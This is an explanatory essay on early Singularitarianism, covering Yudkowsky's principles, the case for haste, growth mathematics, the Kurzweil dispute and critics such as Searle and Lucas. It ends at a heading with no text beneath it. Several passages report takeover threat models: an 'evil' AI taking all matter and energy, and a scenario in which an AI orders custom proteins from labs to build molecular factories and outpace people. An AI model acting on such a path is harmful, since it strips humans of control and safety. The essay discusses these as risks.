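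Globalism requires a person to share the fate of the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky describes a woman who fails this requirement. She believes that the first person to upload, or transfer their mind into a computer, will gain control of everything and leave everyone else behind, and she wants to be that person. Her success would count as a Singularity, but Yudkowsky calls her a "posthumanist". He compares her to a person who wants liberty only for themselves, who is not a libertarian and could just as well favor a dictatorship.

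This principle still allows selfish motives. A Singularitarian may want to become a god, if they believe everyone else can too. They may expect superintelligence to exterminate humanity, if they accept that it will kill them as well. And if they think the first group to build AI will control the universe, they must be willing to let another Singularitarian build it first. Yudkowsky made the principle part of the definition because he feared that people with other aims would take over the idea, and that critics would then be right to call them Nazis.

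### The five descriptive principles

Apotheosis is the hope for the best possible outcome, in which every human being can go on growing in mind and personality forever. Yudkowsky stressed that it was not a promise. He had once been sure that a superintelligence would be highly ethical. He still thought so, but no longer knew whether its ethics would include kindness to people. Superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for "spare atoms". He also gave a personal motive. About 150,000 people die every day, and he could face this because he was working to stop it.

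The principle of Intelligence starts from Vinge's idea that we cannot predict what happens after greater-than-human minds are created. Yudkowsky observed that nearly everyone in the past, including his younger self, would have got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet found the arguments that later changed his mind. He expected at least as many such arguments to remain undiscovered, and wanted a mind capable of finding them. He called this the ultimate reason he was a Singularitarian. The same humility can also support caution, because someone who expects to have missed an argument as deep as any they know has a reason to hesitate before doing anything irreversible.

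The principle of independence means treating the Singularity as a personal goal. A Singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a project, and Bob hires Carol to write the AI. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach their own goal. No one, including Yudkowsky, has authority over Singularitarians in general. He warned that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than the other principles did.

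The remaining two principles support haste. Solidarity is the view that humanity's best chance of survival is to create the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky went further and argued that all of humanity might share the goal even if a superintelligence were certain to kill everyone. He thought dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. That conclusion depends on valuing the successor more than human survival, but a person can accept the rest of the principle without it.

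Nonsuppression means not trying to stop other people's technologies, even frightening ones. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology, the building of machines with molecular precision, would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet. He nevertheless spoke out against banning or regulating it. Besides the danger of driving the work underground, he gave three reasons:

- Some technologists love AI and fear nanotechnology, and others the reverse. If each group sabotaged the other, less thoughtful organizations would end up in charge.
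- Regulation spreads. A politician who looked into nanotechnology for a safety law would soon want to regulate AI too.
- Nobody understands the future well enough to choose. Nanotechnology research might turn out to be necessary for the hardware that AI needs.

The principle forbids only starting a fight. If a project deliberately moves against a Singularitarian or their technology, they may oppose it directly.

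### The case for haste

Yudkowsky's argument in the *Principles* can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence can have a conscience, while a superweapon is blindly destructive. It is better for the superintelligence to come first.
3. Delay would not change these options, and meanwhile people would go on dying of old age.
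4. Bans would not stop dangerous research. They would move it into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.
5. People should therefore create superintelligence as fast as possible.

The first premise is weakest on timing. Yudkowsky argued that if humanity survives another thousand years, someone will eventually build an AI or alter a human brain, whatever the safeguards. This may be true, but it gives no reason to finish within ten years. He needed dates for that, and he estimated them in *The Plan to Singularity*. Each is the year a technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others had arrived to speed it up.

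| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| Contributions from people whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

On these figures, nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI. Yudkowsky thought AI was easier to speed up with money and effort, so he set a target of 2010, with 2005 "being preferable". Uploading was too far off to arrive first. The urgency came almost entirely from the first row of the table, where he put the chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 at 95 percent. That estimate was wrong, and nobody had built anything like the weapons he feared by the end of that period.

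The second premise treats a superweapon and a superintelligence as alternatives, but a superintelligence with no interest in people could itself be the weapon that destroys them. Yudkowsky had described that outcome under Apotheosis. Even a well-meaning superintelligence would need to be able to stop everyone else from using a superweapon. The *Plan* therefore sets the goal as a greater-than-human mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe.

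Yudkowsky had a general method for weighing such risks. For each possible action, multiply the probability of each future by its value, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. In one of his illustrations, the first action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 percent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 percent. A second action lowers these figures to 20 and 45 percent. Suppose that the Singularity is worth 100 points, the war costs *x* points and all other futures count as zero. The two totals are then:

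- first action: 0.50 × 100 − 0.30*x* = 50 − 0.30*x*
- second action: 0.45 × 100 − 0.20*x* = 45 − 0.20*x*

The two actions are equally good when *x* is 50. If the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good, the second action is better, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. The method therefore does not favor haste in itself. Yudkowsky favored haste because he thought waiting would probably lead to war. He admitted that he never did the arithmetic and relied on rough comparisons of size.

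The third premise, that delay causes deaths, is stronger the more likely the Singularity is to go well. If a good Singularity would end death at once and a bad one would kill everybody, a year's delay would cause at most about 55 million deaths, at 150,000 a day. That is 0.9 percent of the roughly six billion people alive in 2000. A year spent on safety would therefore save more people than the delay would lose if it raised the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. If that chance was only one in two to begin with, half a point would be enough. Delay can change the odds of a good outcome, though Yudkowsky was right that it leaves the same options open.

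Worley's FAQ rated the chance of the Singularity going wrong as "high", because nobody at the time had experience writing a generally intelligent program, let alone a Friendly AI, the group's name for an AI with benevolent goals. Worley still opposed delay, arguing that research both brings the Singularity closer and makes it safer. This argument works only if the people who finish first are the ones who did the safety research.

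Yudkowsky supported the fourth premise by arguing that if the Western democracies had refused to develop nuclear weapons during the Second World War, they might have handed victory to Hitler or, later, to Stalin. This comparison supports the case against a ban by one side alone, but it is less relevant to a ban that all the likely developers accept and can verify. He also favored stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, which assumes that coercion can work when a technology is hard to build in secret. The premise also applies only to bans, since a research group that slows down its own project drives nobody underground, although a competitor may finish first.

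Yudkowsky himself later changed his mind about haste.

### What Singularitarians expected

Worley reports that Singularitarians disagreed about when the Singularity would come, but all expected it by about 2030. The boldest thought the hardware already existed and only the software was missing. The earliest dates for a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from a first AI to the Singularity, were between 2005 and 2010. Most agreed that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, a disaster had probably delayed it for a very long time. Worley expected that by 2040 computers would be fast enough to find a suitable AI, as a last resort, by trying huge numbers of programs.

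The FAQ gives catastrophe as the only reason 2030 might pass without a Singularity, so a missed deadline would not count against the forecast. Most people would conclude instead that the problem was harder than expected. Worley also writes that Singularitarians consider the Singularity inevitable, whereas Yudkowsky calls it a possible outcome and says they work for it because it is not fated. The two views are compatible only if "inevitable" means "inevitable unless disaster comes first".

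Singularitarians expected life after the Singularity to be close to utopia, with no involuntary death or suffering. Worley also describes a possible failure, in which an AI told to love its creator turns the universe into copies of that person. The FAQ says such "dumb" failures are easy to prevent, and that the greater concern is an "evil" AI that takes all matter and energy for its own use.

The plan for getting there centered on a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but capable of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky modeled it on Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done original work in areas from games to chip design. In the *Plan*, volunteers would first write a programming language and a basic AI design that anyone could use and modify. Companies would adopt the AI because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and an industry would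 grow around it. A smaller team would then build the seed AI with the industry's help and run it on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky wanted the engineers who understood the AI best to decide what goals it should have, rather than a board of directors, a government or even a vote of Singularitarians. In what he called his "nightmare scenario", the AI is almost ready and the charity's wealthy directors lose their nerve or demand unworkable rules. His position is hard to reconcile with Globalism, under which the Singularity happens to everyone, because it gives people outside the project no say. He answered that these were engineering questions and that making them political would only invite worse meddling.

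### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The first Singularitarian mailing list opened in April 1999. Yudkowsky designed it to answer three complaints about the Extropians' list: there was too little practical discussion, the people talking lacked the resources to act, and too many posts were poor. He approved every subscriber himself. Because he thought the movement had plenty of intelligent people but little money, he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. The rules excluded discussion of ethics, philosophy and whether the Singularity or any other future was desirable in principle.

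A second list, SL4, began in February 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked people by the most advanced technology they could contemplate comfortably. Other groups also used the word "Singularitarian". Sandberg's *Transhuman Page* lists a Singularity Club that offered mutual aid to "Transtopian Singularitarians".

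Yudkowsky was already thinking about a formal organization when he asked other Extropians, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), how two existing futurist institutes had found their funders and volunteers. In the *Plan* he proposed a charity, because investors would insist on keeping the code secret and want products too early. He estimated that it could start with about $100,000, and that $100 million to $1 billion should "definitely" be enough to reach the Singularity. He expected most of the money to come from Silicon Valley millionaires. He also expected to need at least a thousand readers for each useful recruit.

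Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on July 27, 2000. Yudkowsky had written that he was extremely reluctant to be the founder because he wanted to spend his time on the AI. He soon added a note to the *Plan* that much of it was obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources, so a private team could build it without a public project or a new industry.

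The institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried its announcement, in which Yudkowsky described the current work as analyzing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity. The institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, and its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. The *Plan* had made outracing nanotechnology the chief concern in January 2000, but by April 2001 the goals of the AI itself were a main subject of research.

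### Rival definitions

Other definitions followed Yudkowsky's. Kurzweil's requires only understanding the Singularity and reflecting on it. He adds in *The Six Epochs* that truly understanding the Singularity changes a person's view of life in general, so he may think the condition is harder to meet than it sounds. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that other writers use the word for anyone who predicts a Singularity. This is close to Plus's original meaning. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps jokingly, that the activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

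Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, wanted a stricter definition of "Singularitarian", limited to people who advocate developing superintelligence. This would exclude those who use "Singularity" to mean only rapid technical progress. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reports his complaint that competing interpretations had left the word "Singularity" without useful meaning. In an interview that Singularity Weblog's *Singularity Defined and Refined* discusses, he said that people should keep to the "original documents". Yet Yudkowsky's *Principles*, one of those documents, explicitly includes people who define the Singularity by faster progress.

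A more recent definition again leaves out activism. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose author has "singularitarian" printed on a business card, uses the word for an integrated set of views about the possible arrival of human-level AI.

Four imagined people show how far the main definitions differ:

- A forecaster expects the Singularity in 2045 and has changed their retirement plans accordingly, but does nothing to bring it about.
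- An engineer builds AI for the salary. The engineer assumes that a Singularity is coming but has never thought about what it would mean.
- A campaigner works full-time to speed up technology in general, hoping that a Singularity of very rapid progress will end poverty. The campaigner has no interest in superhuman minds.
- An uploader wants to be the first person to become superintelligent and to leave everyone else behind.

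| Person | Plus | Yudkowsky | Anissimov | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Campaigner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uploader | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |

The engineer may do more to create superintelligence than anyone else in the table, but doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition because that is not the purpose of the engineer's work. Being paid does not disqualify the engineer, since Yudkowsky thought that full-time Singularitarians should receive salaries. An engineer who took the same job to bring about the Singularity would qualify. Whether the uploader meets Anissimov's definition depends on whether wanting superintelligence for oneself counts as advocating it.

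Plus's definition covers all four, at least in the version about belief. The version that Yudkowsky quotes requires a person to advocate the idea, which excludes a forecaster who never mentions the forecast. Kurzweil's definition covers some people who oppose the whole project, because a person who understands the Singularity, dreads it and campaigns for a worldwide ban on AI research has certainly reflected on what it means for their own life.

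## Where Singularitarians and Kurzweil disagree

Kurzweil predicts the Singularity, while Singularitarians are committed to helping bring it about. Merely expecting it does not make someone a Singularitarian, and a Singularitarian might give it only a one in ten chance and spend a career trying to raise that to two in ten.

A person can also hold both views, since an activist who works full-time for the future Kurzweil describes would count as a Singularitarian under Yudkowsky's *Principles*. Yudkowsky and his colleagues came to disagree with Kurzweil mainly about what the Singularity would be like.

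### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky sorted these views into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a more ambitious "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. |
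| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as intelligent can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after that point is completely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, on average, and intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. |

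He named Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates of the first school, Vinge of the second, and Good and himself of the third.

Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support one another. He did not explain how, but the links are easy to infer. If technology accelerates, people will be able to improve on human intelligence sooner. More intelligent minds will then invent things faster, which adds to the acceleration. A world shaped by such minds is also likely to be much stranger than one where ordinary people have better gadgets.

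The strong claims conflict, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099. If computing power doubled every two years from 2007, it would double 46 times and grow about 70 trillion-fold. Once machines on this curve become more intelligent than people, the forecaster is trying to guess what superhuman minds will do, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. The forecaster also assumes that these minds will improve computers no faster than human engineers did. On the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, progress would speed up, because the researchers would think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

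The other two strong claims also conflict with each other. If nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds, nobody can predict that those minds will keep improving themselves.

The strong Event Horizon claim is the hardest of the three to defend. Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to illustrate why. A person must play as well as Deep Blue to predict its moves, but a weak player can predict that it will win. Similarly, people might predict that a superintelligence would achieve its goals without knowing how it would do so.

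### How well the division fits Kurzweil

Listing Kurzweil only under Accelerating Change is somewhat unfair, because his forecast also includes machines that redesign themselves. He quotes Good and Vinge at length in *The Six Epochs*. He also quotes Michael Anissimov, who expected a "fundamental discontinuity" once the first superhuman mind began to improve itself. The chapter ends with an imaginary conversation in which Charles Darwin says that machines at human level would design their own successors, which "closes the loop". When Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, calls this a precarious runaway, Darwin replies that evolution is basically the same thing. Two years later, Yudkowsky also used the phrase "closes the loop" to describe the intelligence explosion.

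Kurzweil also accepts a mild version of the Event Horizon. In 2005 he wrote that he found it difficult, "although not impossible", to see beyond the Singularity, and that people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterward. In his 2024 book, he says nobody can describe that life with confidence, but he expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

Yudkowsky's criticism does apply to Kurzweil's strong claim. Kurzweil predicts that by about 2099 the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as unaided human intelligence. He bases this on a curve that continues unchanged after superhuman machines arrive. His defense is that his formula for acceleration already includes self-improvement. They therefore disagree about whether a single formula can describe progress both when people do the research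 and when machines do it.

Singularitarians sometimes mixed up the three schools too. Worley explains the Singularity by starting with the shrinking time gaps between language, the printing press, computers and the internet, then describing an AI that redesigns its own processor, and finally comparing the Singularity to a horizon. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues treat "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion and cite Kurzweil's 2005 book as an example of that usage.

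### Exponential and finite-time growth

An exponential curve is finite on every date, whereas "finite-time" growth reaches infinity on a particular date. Worley's example of a self-improving AI involves finite-time growth. The AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. If the first redesign takes two years, as in Yudkowsky's half-serious example, the speed would become infinite after four years.

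| Years from the start | Speed if every doubling takes two years | Speed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 3.996 | 4.0 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,024 | No value (the curve ends at year 4) |

Nobody could tell the two processes apart after the first doubling. By the tenth, one machine is 256 times as fast as the other.

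The doubling times in Kurzweil's double exponential also shrink, but more slowly. In a simple version of such a curve, the first doubling takes 2 years, the second 2/2, the third 2/3 and so on. Ten doublings then take about 5.9 years, a hundred take 10.4 and a thousand take 15. The total eventually passes any number of years, so the curve never reaches infinity. A curve reaches infinity in finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay below some limit.

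An equation in the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book shows that a small change can turn exponential growth into growth that reaches infinity on some date. If knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to W^a, the growth is exponential when a is exactly 1. When a is even slightly more than 1, knowledge becomes infinite, and a larger a brings the date closer.

For example, suppose W starts growing at a rate that would double it in two years. If a is 2, W reaches infinity in about 2.9 years. If a is 1.1, it takes about 29 years, by which time exponential growth from the same start would have multiplied W by about 22,000. Setting a to 1 or 1.1 gives similar curves for the first few years, and historical data are rarely precise enough to tell them apart. A good fit to past data therefore cannot show which kind of growth will follow.

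Neither side expects anything to become infinite. They disagree about how steep the rise will be before it meets physical limits.

### The chain reaction

In his strong claim, Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. The process dies out if k is below 1 and grows without limit if k is above 1, so a small difference near 1 decides the outcome. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 others, which lead to 0.81 more, and so on, until progress stops at a total of 10, including the first. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round produces about 117 improvements and the hundredth about 13,800.

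In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the example of the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron produced an average of k = 1.0006 new neutrons, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

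k determines whether a chain reaction grows, but the time between rounds determines how fast. If that time is constant, a k above 1 produces ordinary exponential growth. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the rounds also get shorter, as they do for Worley's AI. An intelligence explosion does not require this, because exponential growth with a doubling time of a few days would also leave people far behind.

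Fermi knew when the pile would become self-sustaining because he understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave. Yudkowsky points out that the result could have been disastrous if Fermi had assumed that the graph of neutron levels would continue as before. The same worry applies to forecasts that extend a curve without a theory of what produces it, although Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to intelligence.

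He describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Intelligence fizzle (k below 1):** Each gain in ability costs far more than the last, and self-improvement peters out.
- **Intelligence combustion (k slightly above 1):** AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up along with it.
- **Intelligence explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds):** One AI improves its own software or takes over more computers, and pulls far ahead of everyone else.

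Kurzweil's forecast most resembles the intelligence combustion, though Yudkowsky associates that outcome with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argues for the explosion, but he calls the size of the returns an open problem and does not estimate k for AI.

### A point-by-point comparison

| Question | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and the early Singularitarians |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the change? | Feedback that has run through all of evolution and technology | Minds that can improve their own intelligence |
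| Can anyone date it? | Yes: 2045 | They first gave dates up to 2030, but Yudkowsky later stopped trusting such estimates |
| Do people merge with the machines? | Yes, starting in the 2030s | Perhaps, but AI may overtake people first |
| Will it turn out well? | Probably, since the new intelligence will grow out of human civilization | Only if engineers give the AI the right goals |
| What should a believer do? | Understand it, prepare for it and live long enough to see it | Work to bring it about quickly and safely |

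Yudkowsky once used the same kind of calculation as Kurzweil to date the Singularity. In a passage from his website that a blogger quotes in *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, he combines computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to get the year 2021. He then adds that he would "like to do it sooner", which makes sense only if the date depends partly on what people do.

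Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, called Moore's law a "red herring" that cannot predict when AI will arrive. By 2013 he listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably cannot. He had come to expect most of the gains from better algorithms, and he thought an AI would be more likely to spread onto existing computers than to wait for factories to make better chips. These views moved him further from Kurzweil and from Worley's example of an AI that redesigns its processor.

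**Merger.** People who merge with machines could also start an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's first example in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is of people who use brain-computer interfaces to design better ones. The disagreement is about whether merger or human-level AI comes first. Kurzweil expects human-level AI a few years before people connect their brains to the cloud, a gap too short to matter much if AI progress stays on trend.

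This disagreement could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which can deliver custom proteins within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and then much faster processors. The AI would surpass people before they had time to develop brain implants, let alone test them.

Kurzweil's optimism about AI depends partly on how he expects engineers to build it. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* says that Kurzweil "finesses" the danger by assuming that machines modeled on human brains would have human values built in. It agrees that this would be a wise way to build them, but suggests that other methods could produce self-learning machines one or two decades earlier.

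This criticism has proved partly right. The language models that Kurzweil cited in 2024 as signs of progress were trained on enormous amounts of text, not copied from brain scans. They may have absorbed some human values from the text, but that gives less reason for confidence than copying the brain would.

Human values would not guarantee a good outcome either. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* argues that people who enhance their brains would keep their competitive instincts. Without regulation, differences in intelligence between people could exceed the current gap between people and their pets, and the most intelligent might treat the rest like pets. This objection applies even if humans merge with machines exactly as Kurzweil expects.

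Yudkowsky thinks a very fast rise in an AI's intelligence could be good or bad, depending entirely on the AI's goals, and therefore on whether its programmers have worked out how to make it Friendly.

Kurzweil prepares for the Singularity by trying to stay alive. According to the profile *i robot*, at 61 he followed a strict diet and took 150 supplements a day so that he could live until 2045, when he would be 97. This plan is sensible for someone who thinks long-term trends have more or less fixed the date, but someone who thinks the date depends on a few research projects has more reason to join one. Worley urges even readers who fear the Singularity to work on safe AI and nanotechnology instead of trying to stop the research.

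### What observation would tell the views apart

The historical record cannot show which side is right, for a reason Yudkowsky gives in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Computing power might double with every 18 months of calendar time, or with every 18 months that researchers spend thinking and experimenting. Human brains work at a constant speed, so both rules have always given the same curve. They would diverge if the researchers were programs running on the computers they were improving. Doublings would still take 18 months each under the first rule, but would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 under the second.

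Delays would also be shorter. If chip design got stuck on a problem that would take people ten years of thinking to solve, researchers who thought and experimented 1,000 times as fast would solve it in less than four days.

Yudkowsky calls this scenario unrealistic. It assumes that robots and laboratory equipment speed up along with the researchers, and it makes minds faster without making them better at thinking. In the comments, Hanson objected that the model is "extremely stark" and omits features that even simple models of economic growth include.

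Even so, the scenario suggests watching whether progress stays on its earlier trend or speeds up once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Only a sharp acceleration would count against Kurzweil, because his own curve accelerates slightly. Under the formula he fitted in 2005, the doubling time of computing power per dollar falls from about ten months in 2029 to about eight months in 2045. In Worley's example, it would fall from ten months to five after a single doubling.

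To test the two views, researchers would have to measure what AI systems can do and how quickly that changes, as well as what computers cost. If most gains come from better algorithms, AI could improve explosively while chip prices stayed on trend. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research therefore matter to the dispute.

Each speed-up would also have to lead to further speed-ups. Yudkowsky compares a program that makes itself faster once and then stops to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. The man's income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he reinvested the interest, his income would grow every year.

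Yudkowsky thought the chip industry of 2008 was in much the same position. Its engineers already used computers, but he guessed that giving them machines from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time only from about 18 months to 17. One reader objected that nobody could design modern chips on old computers. Yudkowsky replied that clusters of old machines would probably do, but admitted he lacked inside knowledge of the industry. If he was right, the feedback Kurzweil saw in computer-aided design was weak while people did most of the thinking, and its effect up to 2008 is a poor guide to what would happen once machines took over that thinking.

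## The critics who say no program can match a human mind

Kurzweil's forecast and Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI both assume that software can do what a human mind does. Several philosophers and scientists argue that this is impossible in principle, even with more time and faster computers. Their arguments concern two questions: whether a machine could understand anything or be conscious, and whether it could outperform people at intellectual work. These questions are separate, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess whether or not it understood the game.

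Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines be able to design better machines, which they could do without being conscious. Kurzweil's forecast requires consciousness as well, because he expects human minds to become mostly nonbiological. If the artificial parts were not conscious, people who moved their thinking into them might gradually stop having experiences at all.

### Chalmers's two arguments that human-level AI is possible

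The Australian philosopher David Chalmers thinks that human-level AI is possible and gives two arguments for it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the first the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior.
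3. An emulation of the brain would be a human-level AI.
4. Unless something keeps people from using this ability, there will therefore be human-level AI.

Chalmers notes that every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense. He thinks emulation is possible because computers can, in principle, simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes.

His second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to do the same much faster. This argument does not require anyone to understand the brain, but Chalmers grants that evolution may have needed enormous luck. That is hard to assess, because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded, however rare such planets are. Their existence shows that matter can produce intelligence, but it is little evidence of how difficult that is.

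The main critics each reject a step of the emulation argument. Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus deny that any computer could reproduce human thinking, while Searle denies that a successful emulation would have a mind. Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside by defining intelligence purely by behavior. He reasons that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

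A critic can also hold that the mind is partly nonphysical and affects the brain in ways no machine could reproduce. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this form. He does not consider the question entirely settled.

### Gödel's theorem and the argument of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem proves that minds are not machines. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements. Any formal system that is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, and capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

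Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, explains Gödel's proof with a formula that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false and the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it. Since that is what the formula states, the formula is true.

Lucas applies the theorem to minds as follows:

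1. Every machine is a formal system in physical form.
2. For any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is therefore a true formula that the machine cannot prove.
3. A human mind can see that this formula is true.
4. No machine is therefore a complete model of the human mind.

The usual reply to the third step is that a person has to know that the machine's system is consistent to see that the formula is true. Without knowing this, the person can establish only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960.

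If a person's reasoning follows some formal system, then to do better than that system, the person would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and people have no obvious way around the same limit. Even careful thinkers contradict themselves without noticing. In 1902, the second volume of Gottlob Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was already at the printer when Bertrand Russell wrote him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

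The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence that amounts to "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Anyone else can assert it without contradiction, but that hardly makes them more intelligent than Lucas. A machine's inability to prove its own Gödel formula may also be a poor measure of its intelligence.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), concluding that human understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers points out that, if so, engineers might build devices that use the same processes. Lucas allowed that people might one day build something out of silicon that has a mind of its own. Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he had set out to show that minds are not Turing machines, the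 idealized computers Turing had described.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that the argument, if correct, would refute the view that a machine could in principle have all human cognitive abilities. But the argument identifies only a very unusual kind of statement that a given machine could not prove. That machine could still be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, which is all that superintelligence requires.

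### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle published his best-known argument against AI in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the symbols by shape, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. The argument is:

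1. A computer program works only by applying formal rules to symbols.
2. Applying formal rules to symbols is not enough to understand what they mean, as the person in the room shows.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough, on its own, for understanding.

A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the person memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, the person would be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese.

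The scale of the task makes the example less convincing. Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A person doing one calculation per second would need about 300 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity. Intuitions about a person with a book may not be reliable for a process of that size. This is a reason to be less confident that the system wouldn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't show that it would.

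In April 1999 Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. He described the book as an extended reflection on Moore's law and pointed out that Kurzweil had invented the "laws" meant to sustain progress once silicon reached its limits. He also used the Chinese Room to argue that a faster computer is no closer to consciousness. Moravec replied in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999) that the review exposed a "chasm" between the intuitions of traditional philosophers and the findings of newer sciences of the mind.

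Searle had written that a computer manipulates symbols that are meaningless in themselves. In a response that a colleague excerpted on a mailing list in 2001, Kurzweil argued that the same reasoning would show that the human brain understands nothing. The brain works by changing the connections between neurons and the concentrations of chemicals, which have no meaning in themselves either, yet people understand things.

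Kurzweil's reply shows that a system can understand even if none of its parts do, but not that running the right program is enough to produce understanding. Searle agreed that brains produce understanding, but he attributed this to their biology and thought a simulated brain would not understand anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

Searle's disagreement with Kurzweil is only about understanding. His Chinese room example assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so it cannot show that a machine would perform worse than people. If Searle is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicts would be much less attractive.

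### Dreyfus on skill, the body and the first step

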